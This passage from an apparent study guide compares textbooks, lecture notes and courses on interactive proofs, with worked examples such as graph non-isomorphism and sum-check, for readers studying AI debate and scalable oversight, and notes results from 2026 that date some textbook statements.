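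The free draft of *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) is two years older than the printed book, and Arora and Barak warn on its title page that some chapters "are more finished than others". The chapter on interactive proofs is missing figures and has question marks in place of several citations. Arora and Barak also rearranged later chapters before publication, so a reader following a reference to the printed book should look for the chapter by title rather than number.

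Goldreich's *Computational Complexity: A Conceptual Perspective* spends more pages than the others explaining why definitions take the form they do. It covers interactive proofs, zero knowledge and PCPs in a single chapter, which makes it easier to see them as variations on one idea. But a reader who wants only the statement of a theorem may have to read several pages of discussion first.

Two of Goldreich's other works cover material that the textbook treats briefly or not at all. His survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2018) covers single-prover proofs with the same time limits as doubly-efficient debate, and is good preparation for the paper by Chen and colleagues. The two-volume *Foundations of Cryptography* gives the definitions that readers of the zero-knowledge oversight paper by Chiesa and colleagues are expected to know. The first volume (2001) covers zero knowledge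 and witness hiding, and the second (2004) covers digital signatures.

*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) is about verifiable computing, in which someone has an untrusted machine run a program and wants proof that it ran the program correctly. The published edition has 564 pages in 19 chapters and costs $99 in paperback or $290 as an e-book. Few readers need to buy it, because the technical content of the free draft has been stable since April 2022, according to Thaler's web page for the manuscript. Older material may use different chapter numbers, because Thaler has since split the old Chapter 4 into Chapters 4 and 5, and the old Chapter 13 into Chapters 14 to 16.

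A debate researcher needs only some of those 19 chapters. Chapters 2 to 4 cover randomised checking, definitions and interactive proofs. Chapters 8 to 10 cover proofs with several provers, PCPs and interactive oracle proofs, in which a prover sends long messages and the verifier reads a few places in each. Guan and colleagues build their rewinding protocol from an interactive oracle proof. Such proofs date from 2016, so the three older books do not cover them. Chapter 11 covers zero knowledge. Much of the rest is about engineering short cryptographic proofs, which no debate protocol uses so far.

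### One example in four styles

All four books define interactive proofs and give *graph non-isomorphism* as an early example. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by links. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other.

A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving a renumbering of the points that turns one into the other, so graph isomorphism is in NP. Proving that two graphs are *not* isomorphic looks harder, because the prover would have to rule out every renumbering, and a graph with 20 points has more than two billion billion of them.

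Proving that two graphs are not isomorphic becomes easy when the verifier can use randomness and exchange messages with the prover. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, randomly renumbers its vertices and sends the result to the prover, who must say which graph the verifier picked.

For example, G₁ could be the path 1–2–3–4, and G₂ a star in which point 1 is linked to 2, 3 and 4. If the verifier picks G₁, her renumbering might produce the links 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. No point in this new graph has three links, so the prover knows that she did not start from the star. When the graphs differ, an unbounded prover can always answer correctly.

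Now suppose G₂ is instead another path, 2–4–1–3. A four-point path can be numbered in 12 different ways, and randomly renumbering either graph produces each of the 12 with the same probability, so the prover can't learn which graph the verifier chose from the one he receives. However powerful he is, he guesses right half the time, and the verifier catches him over repeated rounds, as in the test with the red and green balls.

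Sipser begins with this example, describing the protocol in ordinary prose before defining a verifier and a prover as mathematical functions. Goldreich first discusses what a proof is and gives the definition, then presents the example as a first sign of what interaction can do.

Arora and Barak start with a verifier that may ask questions but may not toss coins. The prover can predict every question, so he can write down the whole conversation in advance and hand it over. That transcript is an ordinary NP proof, so interaction adds no power. This argument takes them half a page. They then add the coins and illustrate them with a woman who says she can tell Coke from Pepsi and takes a blind test 50 times. The formal definition comes next, followed by the graphs.

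Thaler defines an interactive proof for the value of a function, because his readers want to check a program's output. The prover first claims that f(x) = y, and soundness protects the verifier from accepting a wrong y. Graph non-isomorphism appears later, in the chapter on zero knowledge, as a protocol in which a verifier who follows the rules learns nothing from the prover's answer, because she already knows which graph she picked.

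The definitions also use different numbers.

| Book | Claim | Honest prover succeeds | Cheating prover succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sipser | x is in the language | at least 2/3 of the time | at most 1/3 |
| Arora and Barak | x is in the language | at least 2/3 | at most 1/3 |
| Goldreich | x is in the language | always | at most 1/2 |
| Thaler | f(x) = y | at least 2/3 | at most 1/3 |

The textbooks require different success rates of an honest prover, but their definitions all lead to the same class of problems. Repeating the protocol removes most of the difference. If an honest prover succeeds two thirds of the time, a majority vote over 101 runs goes against him less than once in a thousand. Goldreich requires the honest prover to always succeed, which repetition alone can't guarantee. Arora and Barak call the step from "nearly always" to "always" nontrivial and note that it follows from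 the proof of IP = PSPACE. They also point out that requiring every cheating prover to always fail would make the verifier's randomness useless and shrink the class to NP.

#### Showing the prover the coins

Arora and Barak show that the problem can be solved without keeping the verifier's coins secret, even though a prover who saw them in the graph protocol would know which graph she picked. They do this by turning the question into one about counting, and their argument is an example of how much harder a graduate text is.

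A symmetry of a graph is a renumbering that leaves it unchanged. The four-point path has 2 symmetries (leaving it alone and reversing it) and 12 numbered versions. The four-point star has 6 symmetries and 4 numbered versions. Multiplying the number of symmetries by the number of versions gives 24 in both cases. For any graph with n points it gives n!, the number of ways to order n things.

The prover and verifier therefore consider the set of all pairs that consist of a numbered version of G₁ or G₂ and one of its symmetries. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the set has 48 members. If they are isomorphic, G₁ and G₂ give the same pairs, so the set has 24. The prover has to convince the verifier that the set is large.

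The verifier picks a random *hash function*, which here maps each pair to one of 128 values, and a random target value, and shows both to the prover. He wins the round if he can produce a pair that maps to the target and prove that it belongs to the set. If the set has 24 members, he can win at most 19% of the time (24/128). If it has 48, he can win at least 28% of the time. The verifier repeats the round many times and accepts if he wins more than 22.5% of them.

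The hash functions must be *pairwise independent*, meaning that any two different inputs land on any two given outputs with probability 2⁻²ᵏ, where k is the length of the output in bits. In the example k is 7, so the probability is 1 in 16,384. The definition in the free draft has a misprint, giving the probability as 2⁻²ⁿ, where n is the length of the input, but the proof that follows uses the correct value.

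The same idea leads to a general theorem that any interactive proof with k messages has a version with at most k + 2 messages in which the verifier hides nothing. Arora and Barak state the theorem but prove only the graph case.

### Why Mullins pairs two of the books

Arora and Barak leave gaps, which are the main reason to read a second book. Right after defining IP, they list six facts about it, including that IP lies inside PSPACE, and set them as an exercise. They explain most of the six in a sentence or two, which is enough only for readers who have seen similar arguments.

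In *Resources for Learning Computational Complexity Theory*, Mullins (2021) recommends Arora and Barak together with Part 3 of Sipser. His guide is for people who want to reach the introductory graduate level, especially those without a computer science degree. He says Arora and Barak seems to be the consensus choice, citing its clear and concise treatment of the core topics, its wide coverage and its free draft.

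Sipser covers fewer topics but explains the early ones at greater length. Mullins singles out the "proof idea" before many of Sipser's proofs, which explains the strategy in plain language. A lecturer would normally say this aloud, so people who work through a book alone miss it. Mullins considers Goldreich's book an alternative companion to Arora and Barak, because it too has helpful explanations where theirs are thin. He found only a few formatting problems in Goldreich's free draft.

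This is one person's judgement, and Mullins was not writing for debate researchers. His reasons still apply to them, since the 2018 theorem uses the topics that Sipser explains most. Neither book covers arguments or interactive oracle proofs in the depth that the single-prover papers of 2026 require, so a reader needs Thaler for those topics.

### Three other books

*Additional Useful Resources*, the University of Waterloo's reading list for a complexity course with no required textbook, lists Avi Wigderson's *Mathematics and Computation* alongside Sipser, Arora and Barak, and Goldreich. Wigderson surveys the whole field and its links to the rest of mathematics, mostly without full proofs. The book is better for learning why a result matters than how to use it.

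Scott Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus* grew out of lectures and keeps their informal tone. One chapter covers interactive proofs and circuit lower bounds, and is a good first read for someone put off by the formal definitions.

*Building Cryptographic Proofs from Hash Functions*, by Alessandro Chiesa and Eylon Yogev, is far more specialised. On the *Zero Knowledge* podcast, Chiesa said they chose rigour and depth over breadth so that doctoral students, ambitious undergraduates and engineers could work through the security proofs without the authors' help. Yogev said they picked proofs built only from hash functions because that part of the field has stopped changing quickly. The book models a hash function as a *random oracle*, a black box that returns a fresh random answer to each new query. This differs from the oracles in the debate papers that stand for human judgement,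 whose answers follow no known rule.

### What the results of 2026 change

Most of what these books teach is still current. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow described introductory theory as a course whose main theorems don't change. But he now presents NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, because today's software solves many practical instances of NP-complete problems. Textbooks long treated it as a reason to give up on finding a fast algorithm. Researchers still use the books for reference. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (October 2026), for example, cites the textbooks by Arora and Barak and by Goldreich for background on complexity classes.

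The open problems and working assumptions have become outdated much faster. All four books appeared before 2026, when AI systems began to settle major questions in complexity theory.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an unproven conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-variable conditions has a satisfying assignment. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with n variables.

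OpenAI announced a faster algorithm on 26 October 2026, with a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The next day Anthropic published its own, also with a Lean proof, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Human researchers soon simplified the argument. By late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

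The new exponent is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the constant of proportionality were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would equal n at 2¹⁶ variables and would not fall to half of n until 2²⁵⁶ variables. The actual constants are much worse. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

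Readers can therefore no longer rely on textbook results that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis or its stronger variant, SETH, which implied it. These results may still be true, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) points out, but they have lost their support. One example is the claim that finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network of n people takes time exponential in n.

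Most of these conclusions still hold in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps, for any constant ε above zero. Old lower bounds with n in the exponent now have n^(1−ε), and those with √n, such as the bound for 3-SAT on planar formulas, have n^(1/2−ε). Finer distinctions, such as between k and k log k in an exponent, are lost under the weaker hypothesis.

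The new algorithm does not change the theory of NP-completeness or bring P versus NP closer to an answer. It also does not speed up every problem in NP, because translating another problem into 3-SAT usually adds so many variables that the gain is lost. Fortnow writes that 3-SAT would need an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n for this route to give subexponential algorithms for all of NP, and the new algorithm is far from that.

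One basic textbook theorem is still correct, but a stronger version is now known. Introductory courses prove that a deterministic machine can simulate T steps of a nondeterministic one (a machine that may guess) in about 2^(cT) steps, for some constant c. Fortnow reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the new algorithm brings the exponent slightly below T for machines with several tapes.

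The proofs about interactive proofs do not use the hypothesis, so IP = PSPACE, the PCP theorem, the graph protocol and the 2018 debate theorem all remain correct as printed.

#### Quantum proofs with two messages

In a quantum interactive proof, the verifier has a quantum computer and the messages consist of qubits. Researchers already knew that such proofs decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, as classical ones do, and that three messages are always enough. In November 2026, Liu's *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* showed that two are enough (QIP(2) = PSPACE).

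The proof starts from a standard textbook tool, the sum-check protocol for TQBF. Liu turns a quantified formula into a small randomised program. Some choice of inputs makes the program's output perfectly uniform if and only if the formula is true.

The verifier creates pairs of entangled qubits, keeps one qubit from each pair and sends the other to the prover. An honest prover returns a quantum state that encodes the right choice of inputs, and the verifier runs the program backwards to check it. A true formula always passes, but a false one may fail only rarely. If the sum-check protocol has nine rounds, Liu's bound guarantees a failure only about once in 20 million runs. The verifier therefore runs many copies at once, and the number needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

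*Quantum Proofs* by Thomas Vidick and John Watrous (2016) and other surveys state that quantum proofs need at most three messages. This is still true, but Liu's theorem lowers the bound. Passages that list the power of two-message quantum proofs as an open problem are also out of date.

What the textbooks teach about classical messages still holds. A classical proof with any constant number of messages can be reduced to two, but Liu notes that reducing polynomially many messages to a constant number would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level, which complexity theorists do not expect. The number of rounds therefore still matters in classical proofs, and none of the debate papers uses quantum ones.

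#### Other statements to update

Several other problems that textbooks present as open now have answers. The largest group of answers comes from the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Fortnow described them the next day in *Open No More* (2026).

- **The Unique Games Conjecture** is now a theorem, with a Lean proof. It belongs to the part of PCP theory that explains why many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found the paper impossible to read without AI help, so textbook explanations may take a while.
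- **Randomness and memory.** Problems that a randomised program can solve with memory proportional to log n can also be solved without randomness in the same amount of memory, up to a constant factor. Textbooks write this as L = BPL and list it as a conjecture.
- **Matrix multiplication** takes about n^2.25 steps for two n-by-n matrices, where books from the early 2020s give about n^2.37. Thaler's Chapter 2 uses this problem to show that checking can be cheaper than computing. The verifier multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector, which takes about n² steps. The gap has narrowed, but the example still works.
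- **VP versus VNP**, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, also has an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported dual proofs of the conjecture on 3 December 2026.

In *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, Tal and colleagues (2026) constructed an oracle relative to which quantum computers can efficiently solve problems that have no interactive proof with one classical prover. Together with another 2026 paper, this gives the first oracle that separates proofs with one prover from proofs with several, an oracle Fortnow had asked for in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The result does not contradict IP = PSPACE, because that theorem does not relativise.

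Parts of Thaler's book, the newest of the four, may be the most exposed to faster algorithms. Chapters 12 and 14 build proof systems on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, and Chapter 15 uses *pairings*, algebraic maps between groups of a related kind. Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 result that turns the new satisfiability algorithms into a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, the groups that most such systems use. Given Szeider's calculation, a subexponential algorithm does not necessarily threaten real keys, but it weakens the case for treating these problems as safely hard. Guan and colleagues count this among their reasons for avoiding cryptography in AI oversight. The interactive proofs in Thaler's Chapter 4 are sound against provers with unlimited computing power, so no faster algorithm can undermine them.

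## Lecture notes, recorded lectures and university courses

Much of the textbook material is also free online in lecture notes, slides and videos. A general complexity course usually spends one to four of its about 25 lectures on interactive proofs. Most of these courses follow Arora and Barak's book. AI safety courses teach much less of the theory, and some leave it out.

### Recorded lectures

Michael Sipser's undergraduate course at MIT, 18.404J, is the easiest place to start. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Notes* (2020) lists 25 lectures with slides, and the same site has videos, problem sets and exams. Lectures 17 to 19 cover PSPACE, PSPACE-complete problems and games, which is nearly everything needed to understand the 2018 debate theorem. Part of lecture 22 covers oracles, and the last two lectures cover interactive proofs.

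Sipser puts short quizzes in his slides. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 25*, he asks which pairs of graphs the non-isomorphism protocol would accept if the prover could see the verifier's coin tosses, and the answer is all pairs.

In the final lecture, MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 26*, Sipser gives the main idea behind IP = PSPACE through a slightly weaker theorem; the course does not prove the full result. The weaker theorem is that interactive proofs can decide every problem in coNP, the class of problems whose *no* answers have short proofs. One such problem is whether a formula has no satisfying assignment.

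The course also has few exercises on interactive proofs. In *Problem Set 6*, Sipser (2020) assigns seven problems from his book on memory, randomness and related topics, but none on interactive proofs. The final exam has a question on them, and MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) publishes the solution. The question is about a prover that can do only what a randomised polynomial-time program can do. Such a program could play both prover and verifier, so it could decide alone anything the verifier can decide through the interaction. The same reasoning explains why doubly-efficient proofs with one prover give a faster verifier but don't enlarge the class of problems that can be decided.

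Ryan O'Donnell's Carnegie Mellon course *Graduate Computational Complexity Theory* (2017) covers the subject in much more depth, in four of its twenty-seven 80-minute lectures. Lectures 10 and 11 cover proofs with a constant number of messages. Lecture 16 covers instance checking, in which a user tests a program's answer by running the program on other inputs, and lecture 17 covers IP = PSPACE. Lectures 4, 7 and 8 cover circuits, alternation and oracles, which all appear in the debate papers. O'Donnell expects students to know most of Part 3 of Sipser's book already. He set 11 homework assignments, but they are in the same 120-megabyte PDF as his handwritten notes, so individual topics are slow to find.

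Alessandro Chiesa's Berkeley course, *CS294 F2020* (2020), is entirely about probabilistic proofs. The first four lectures cover the definitions, the sum-check protocol, Adi Shamir's protocol for PSPACE, and the theorem that a verifier does not need to keep its coin flips secret. The fourth lecture gives the general proof of this theorem, which Arora and Barak omit. Each lecture has a video and slides. Students need introductory courses in algorithms and complexity, but no textbook.

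Several other sets of videos cover narrower needs:

- **Efficient provers.** SLMath's *More videos by the speakers* lists lectures from a 2021 summer school at SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley. They include one on doubly-efficient proofs, one on the limits of interactive proofs and two on interactive oracle proofs.
- **Zero knowledge and PCPs.** SLMath's *Related Videos* lists the 2023 school, which had a lecture on zero knowledge and five on PCPs and the tests they rely on.
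- **The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum**, which Chen and colleagues use in *How to Avoid Debate*. MIT's *Advanced Topics in Cryptography* begins with sum-check, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Interactive Proofs and the Sum-Check Protocol, Part 2* (2023). It reaches this protocol and IP = PSPACE by the third lecture, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Continuation of the GKR Protocol and Corollaries* (2023).
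- **Several provers.** A YouTube course from UC Santa Cruz (2022) spends about four lectures getting from graph non-isomorphism to sum-check, then briefly discusses protocols with more than one prover. General courses seldom reach these protocols, although cross-examination in debate depends on the same idea.

Thaler recommends three videos to readers of his book. Two are about an hour long each and cover much of Chapters 2 to 4, and a 90-minute one covers much of Chapters 7 to 10. The 90-minute video uses the old chapter numbers. The second hour-long video includes a protocol for counting triangles in a network and an introduction to doubly-efficient proofs, according to Class Central's *Interactive Proofs*.

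### Written notes

Mark Bun's *Complexity Theory* (2023), from Boston University, is the most complete set of written notes. It has notes for each of the 26 lectures and matches them to sections of Arora and Barak. Part of lecture 20 and all of lectures 21 and 22 cover interactive proofs, and the next two lectures cover PCPs. The notes also cover PSPACE-completeness, oracles, alternation and circuits, so they include most of the background for the debate papers.

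Bun's nine homework assignments are free to download, but he does not post solutions. An exercise in Boston University's *Homework 9* (2020) varies the completeness and soundness probabilities of a proof in which the prover sends one message and the verifier then tosses coins. This exercise is good practice for reading debate theorems, whose guarantees are often probabilities of this kind.

The shortest full treatment is Stephan Mennicke's *Interactive Proof Systems* (2026), a single lecture of 31 slides at TU Dresden that goes from the definition of a verifier to IP = PSPACE. It proves that IP lies inside PSPACE, which Sipser mentions only in a line. The proof shows that a program can compute the prover's best reply using polynomial memory, so even a prover allowed unlimited power never needs more than that. Mennicke leaves several small steps as unanswered questions for the reader and refers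 to Arora and Barak for one of the proofs.

Notes are shorter than textbook chapters partly because the lecturer can choose one route through a proof. Bun, Mennicke and Sipser begin by counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. Beame's *Interactive Proofs* (2016), ten pages of notes from the University of Washington, begins with the *permanent* of a matrix, which is the determinant formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. The permanent of a ten-by-ten matrix expands into ten nine-by-nine permanents, each of which expands into nine smaller ones, and so on until there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, terms. In Beame's protocol, the prover sends one polynomial that passes through the values of all ten smaller permanents. The verifier then picks a random point on it, which leaves one claim to check instead of ten.

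Beame's approach, which begins with the permanent, makes the purpose of the polynomials clear by showing what they save. But he then has to start again with formulas to reach PSPACE, while the counting protocol needs only some changes to get there. University of Washington notes by another lecturer also begin with the permanent, then give a direct protocol for counting.

Lecturers also differ in how they turn "there exists" into arithmetic. For a variable that can be 0 or 1, Bun adds the values of the two cases for "there exists" and multiplies them for "for all". A formula is true if the final number is not zero, but that number can be enormous. With three "for all, there exists" pairs in front of a condition that always holds, Bun's rules start from 1 and give 2, 4, 8, 64, 128 and 16,384. A fourth pair brings the total to more than a billion. The verifier therefore has to calculate modulo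 a large prime that does not divide the answer.

Mennicke and Beame replace the sum a + b with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 if either case is true and 0 otherwise. The final number is then always 0 or 1, which removes this difficulty. Readers who use two sets of notes together should check which rule each uses, because different rules give different intermediate values.

The table compares the main courses.

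| Course | Lectures on interactive proofs | Treatment of IP = PSPACE | Book | Exercises | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT OpenCourseWare (Sipser) | 2 of 25 | proves only that IP contains coNP | Sipser | problem sets; exam with solutions | video, slides |
| O'Donnell | 4 of 27 | one lecture | Arora and Barak | 11 assignments | video, handwritten notes |
| *CS294 F2020* (Chiesa) | at least 4 | one lecture | none | occasional homework | video, slides |
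| Bun | 2 and part of a third, of 26 | proof with the last part sketched | Arora and Barak | 9 assignments, no solutions | typed notes |
| Mennicke | 1 | full protocol, brief analysis | Arora and Barak, for reference | questions in the slides, no answers | slides |
| Beame | 1 | stops before the final protocol | none named | none in the notes | typed notes |

### Errors and missing material

Lecture notes rarely go through the editing that a textbook does. Beame's contain a misprint at a critical point, the definition of *linearisation*. This operation replaces a polynomial with one that has the same values at 0 and 1 but is a straight line in the chosen variable. For one variable the correct formula is

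x·P(1) + (1 − x)·P(0).

Beame's notes have P(1) in both places, where one should be P(0). If P(x) = x², the correct formula gives x, which agrees with x² at 0 and at 1. Beame's version gives 1 everywhere, which is wrong at 0. Bun and Mennicke both have the correct formula, so comparing Beame's notes with either of theirs reveals the mistake.

Wu's *The sum-check protocol*, six clear pages from Penn State, contains a conceptual error that is easy to miss. Wu explains that a constant number of messages with public coins is probably too weak for coNP, but then credits the extra power of interactive proofs to private coins. That power comes from letting the number of messages grow with the input. Private coins aren't needed, since a verifier can make her coins public by adding two messages, as Wu's introduction notes, and the sum-check verifier sends every random number to the prover.

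Mennicke oversimplifies when he calls the graph non-isomorphism protocol a zero-knowledge proof without assuming that the verifier follows the rules. A dishonest verifier could send a graph of her own and learn from the answer which of the two original graphs it is isomorphic to.

Buss (2011), in *Logic, Computation and Randomness*, posts 34 handwritten pages on interactive proofs and warns that they are messy, may contain errors and "were not intended for anyone else to see".

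Other material is missing or hard to access. Beame's notes end just before the interactive protocol for PSPACE, which he had promised for the Friday class. *An Intensive Introduction to Computational Complexity Theory* (Guruswami and O'Donnell, 2009) lists five homework assignments, but the problems and solutions are available only on request. The course page for MIT's *Advanced Complexity Theory* (2024) links to Piazza for the notes, and people outside the class may not be able to enter that discussion site. Bun (2020), in *Complexity Theory*, restricts the lecture videos to registered students with a password.

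Solutions to exercises are the hardest material to find. A complexity course at the University of Illinois Chicago (2025) is one of the few that posts sample answers to its homework. For a longer exercise on delegated computation, students can try a free assignment from MPRI (2026), a master's programme in Paris. A server has to prove that it solved a problem correctly, without sending much data or doing much more work than solving the problem required. The MPRI students had two weeks, and their lecturer told them they could get a good grade without finishing.

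### Courses that join the theory to AI

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, taught a course on cryptography and machine learning at MIT in spring 2026 with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan. The schedule has 26 sessions of 90 minutes, six of which form a module on verification (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*).

- **Lecture 8**, by the guest lecturer Adam Kalai, is on hallucinations in language models and how to reduce them.
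- **Lecture 9** covers cryptographic tools, interactive proofs and zero knowledge.
- **Lecture 10** is on *PAC verification*, in which a prover convinces a verifier with less access to data that a learned model is nearly as accurate as the best of its kind.
- **Lectures 11 and 12** adapt interactive proofs to learning, through self-proving models.
- **Lecture 13** presents the proof-checking language Lean as another approach to verification.

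The general theory therefore gets one lecture, shared with zero knowledge. Bun spends a full 75-minute lecture on IP = PSPACE alone, after a lecture and a half of preparation, so the MIT lecture can hardly cover more than definitions and an example or two. The course adds the step from proofs about a fixed problem to proofs about a model's output. A student who already knows the definitions will get much more from lectures 10 to 12.

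Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan mention debate protocols in their course description, but not in any lecture title. Two later sessions are on alignment. Students need courses in algorithms and introductory machine learning, but not in complexity. They solve problem sets, carry out a project and write up one lecture in groups of two or three.

Debate does appear in the outline for the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course that Yevgeny Liokumovich taught in Toronto and over Zoom in autumn 2026. It was free for students from the institute's partner universities and cost others 500 Canadian dollars. Week 8 is on *scalable oversight*, the problem of how weaker evaluators can supervise stronger AI systems. Its three hours of lectures cover debate, methods that break a task into parts, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's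 labels.

The course has no formal prerequisites. Liokumovich lists probability, learning theory, geometry, optimisation, game theory and logic among the fields it draws on, but not complexity theory. In three hours spread across several topics, the course could introduce the 2018 theorem but would have little time for the later protocols. Students who want more can read the Iliad Intensive curriculum, the first suggested reading.

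The Iliad Intensive is a full-time, month-long alignment course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Its organisers released the materials from the April 2026 course, which include lecture notes and exercises with solutions. The one-day debate module covers more debate theory than any of the university courses. It starts with proof checkers and the difference between formal tasks, where a program can check every step, and tasks that need human judgement. Students then see proofs of the PSPACE theorem for debate and the NEXP theorem for cross-examination.

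The rest of the day covers obfuscated arguments, prover-estimator debate, and the UK AI Security Institute's *safety case* based on debate, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe. The outline does not include sum-check or IP = PSPACE, but the debate papers do not need them. One day is very little time for this material, and the module assumes some theoretical computer science, so it suits people who have already taken a complexity course. Most participants in April recommended the course, although the organisers said the teaching was uneven in quality.

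The Fields Institute also recommends lecture notes from three similar courses, by Roger Grosse at Toronto, Lionel Levine at Cornell and Boaz Barak at Harvard. Barak co-wrote the textbook that most complexity courses follow, but the schedule for his course, *AI Safety* (Barak, 2025), has no session on interactive proofs or debate. Its topics include jailbreaks, scheming, interpretability and the economics of AI. The prerequisites are proofs, probability, information theory, basic machine learning and Python. Lecture recordings are on YouTube.

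Barak left the theory out deliberately. In the comments on *Call for suggestions* (2025), his post about planning the course, he wrote that the question of how a weak agent can verify a strong one is closely related to his background in interactive proofs and PCPs, but that he wanted to keep the course "very empirical". A commenter objected that an empirical science still needs some theory, and that Barak had not taught cryptography, which also deals with adversaries, purely empirically.

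Berkeley's *Computational Complexity Theory* (2025) is a standard graduate complexity course that covers IP = PSPACE, zero knowledge and PCPs. Its outline also includes a unit on machine learning, which covers what transformers, chain-of-thought reasoning and diffusion models can compute, rather than how to check their answers.

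## The sum-check protocol and IP = PSPACE

Most textbooks and courses on interactive proofs lead up to IP = PSPACE. Complexity theorists had little reason to expect this theorem. In 1987 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle relative to which some coNP problems have no interactive proofs, so any proof that every coNP problem has one would need techniques that do not relativise. Bun's notes *IP = PSPACE* date the breakthrough to a single month. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan gave a proof system with several provers for the permanent. By 13 December Nisan, Carsten Lund, Fortnow and Howard Karloff needed only one prover, and on 26 December Adi Shamir extended their method to all of PSPACE.

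Their main tool was the sum-check protocol, which the single-prover papers of 2026 also use.

### The missing opponent

Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula (x₁ or x₂) and not x₃. To convince a verifier of this count, a prover can split it into one satisfying assignment where x₁ = 0 and two where x₁ = 1. He can then split those counts by the value of x₂, and then by x₃, until each count covers a single assignment that the verifier can check herself.

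If he falsely claims four, at least one part of every wrong count is also wrong, so the error can be traced down to a single assignment. In a debate, Bob would point to the wrong part at each split, as he did when counting primes. With only one prover, the verifier has no one to show her which part is wrong. In Sipser's slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Computation* (2020), she first checks every branch, which takes exponential time. If she followed one branch at random, she might find the single wrong assignment only one time in eight, and with 100 variables only one time in 2¹⁰⁰.

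Sipser's slides then fix the protocol by giving the variables values other than 0 and 1, which is possible because a polynomial, unlike a logical formula, can be evaluated at values such as x₁ = 5.

### From a formula to a polynomial

The verifier works with the integers modulo a prime, here 101. She adds, subtracts and multiplies as usual but keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 207 becomes 5 and −23 becomes 78. She can also divide by anything except 0. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which becomes 1. A finite number system with these four operations is called a *finite field*. A finite field keeps the numbers short and lets her pick one uniformly at random, which she could not do with all the integers.

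The modulus has to be prime so that the arithmetic takes place in a field. In a field, a non-zero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d zeros, and the soundness of sum-check depends on this. Modulo 6, which is not prime, X² − X has degree 2 but four zeros (0, 1, 3 and 4).

*Arithmetisation* turns the formula into a polynomial with the same values at 0 and 1:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x
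- "x and y" becomes xy
- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

The example becomes

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃).

This polynomial is 1 at the three satisfying assignments and 0 at the other five, so its values add up to 3. The verifier leaves the brackets in place because multiplying them out could produce exponentially many terms. Arora and Barak point out that with the brackets left in, a formula with m clauses has a polynomial of length proportional to m.

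The prime must also be larger than any possible count. The true sum in the example is 0 modulo 3, so a prover using that prime could convince the verifier of the false claim that the formula has no satisfying assignment. For n variables, Arora and Barak have the prover supply a prime between 2ⁿ and 2²ⁿ, and the verifier tests that it is prime.

### The Schwartz–Zippel lemma

The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* extends the fact about zeros to several variables. Let g be a non-zero polynomial of total degree d over a field F with |F| elements, where the total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term. If we pick a value for each variable at random from F, g is zero there with probability at most d/|F|. For example, xy has total degree 2. Modulo 101, it is zero at 201 of the 10,201 points, and the lemma's upper bound is 202.

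Thaler states the lemma and refers readers elsewhere for the proof, which is short. Group the terms of g by powers of x₁, and let k be the highest power. Its coefficient is a non-zero polynomial in the other variables with degree at most d − k. By the lemma for fewer variables, this coefficient is zero at random values with probability at most (d − k)/|F|. If it is not zero, g becomes a polynomial of degree k in x₁ alone. This polynomial has at most k zeros, so a random x₁ is one of them with probability at most k/|F|. These two bounds add up to d/|F|.

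Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree on at most a d/|F| fraction of all points, since their difference is a non-zero polynomial. Sum-check needs this only for polynomials in one variable, but the version with several variables becomes important for encoded proofs that a verifier reads in only a few places.

### Sum-check on the example

The prover claims that p adds up to 3. In each round he leaves one variable free, sums over the values 0 and 1 of all later variables, and sends the resulting polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim. She then picks a random number from the field, called a challenge, and the polynomial's value there becomes the next claim.

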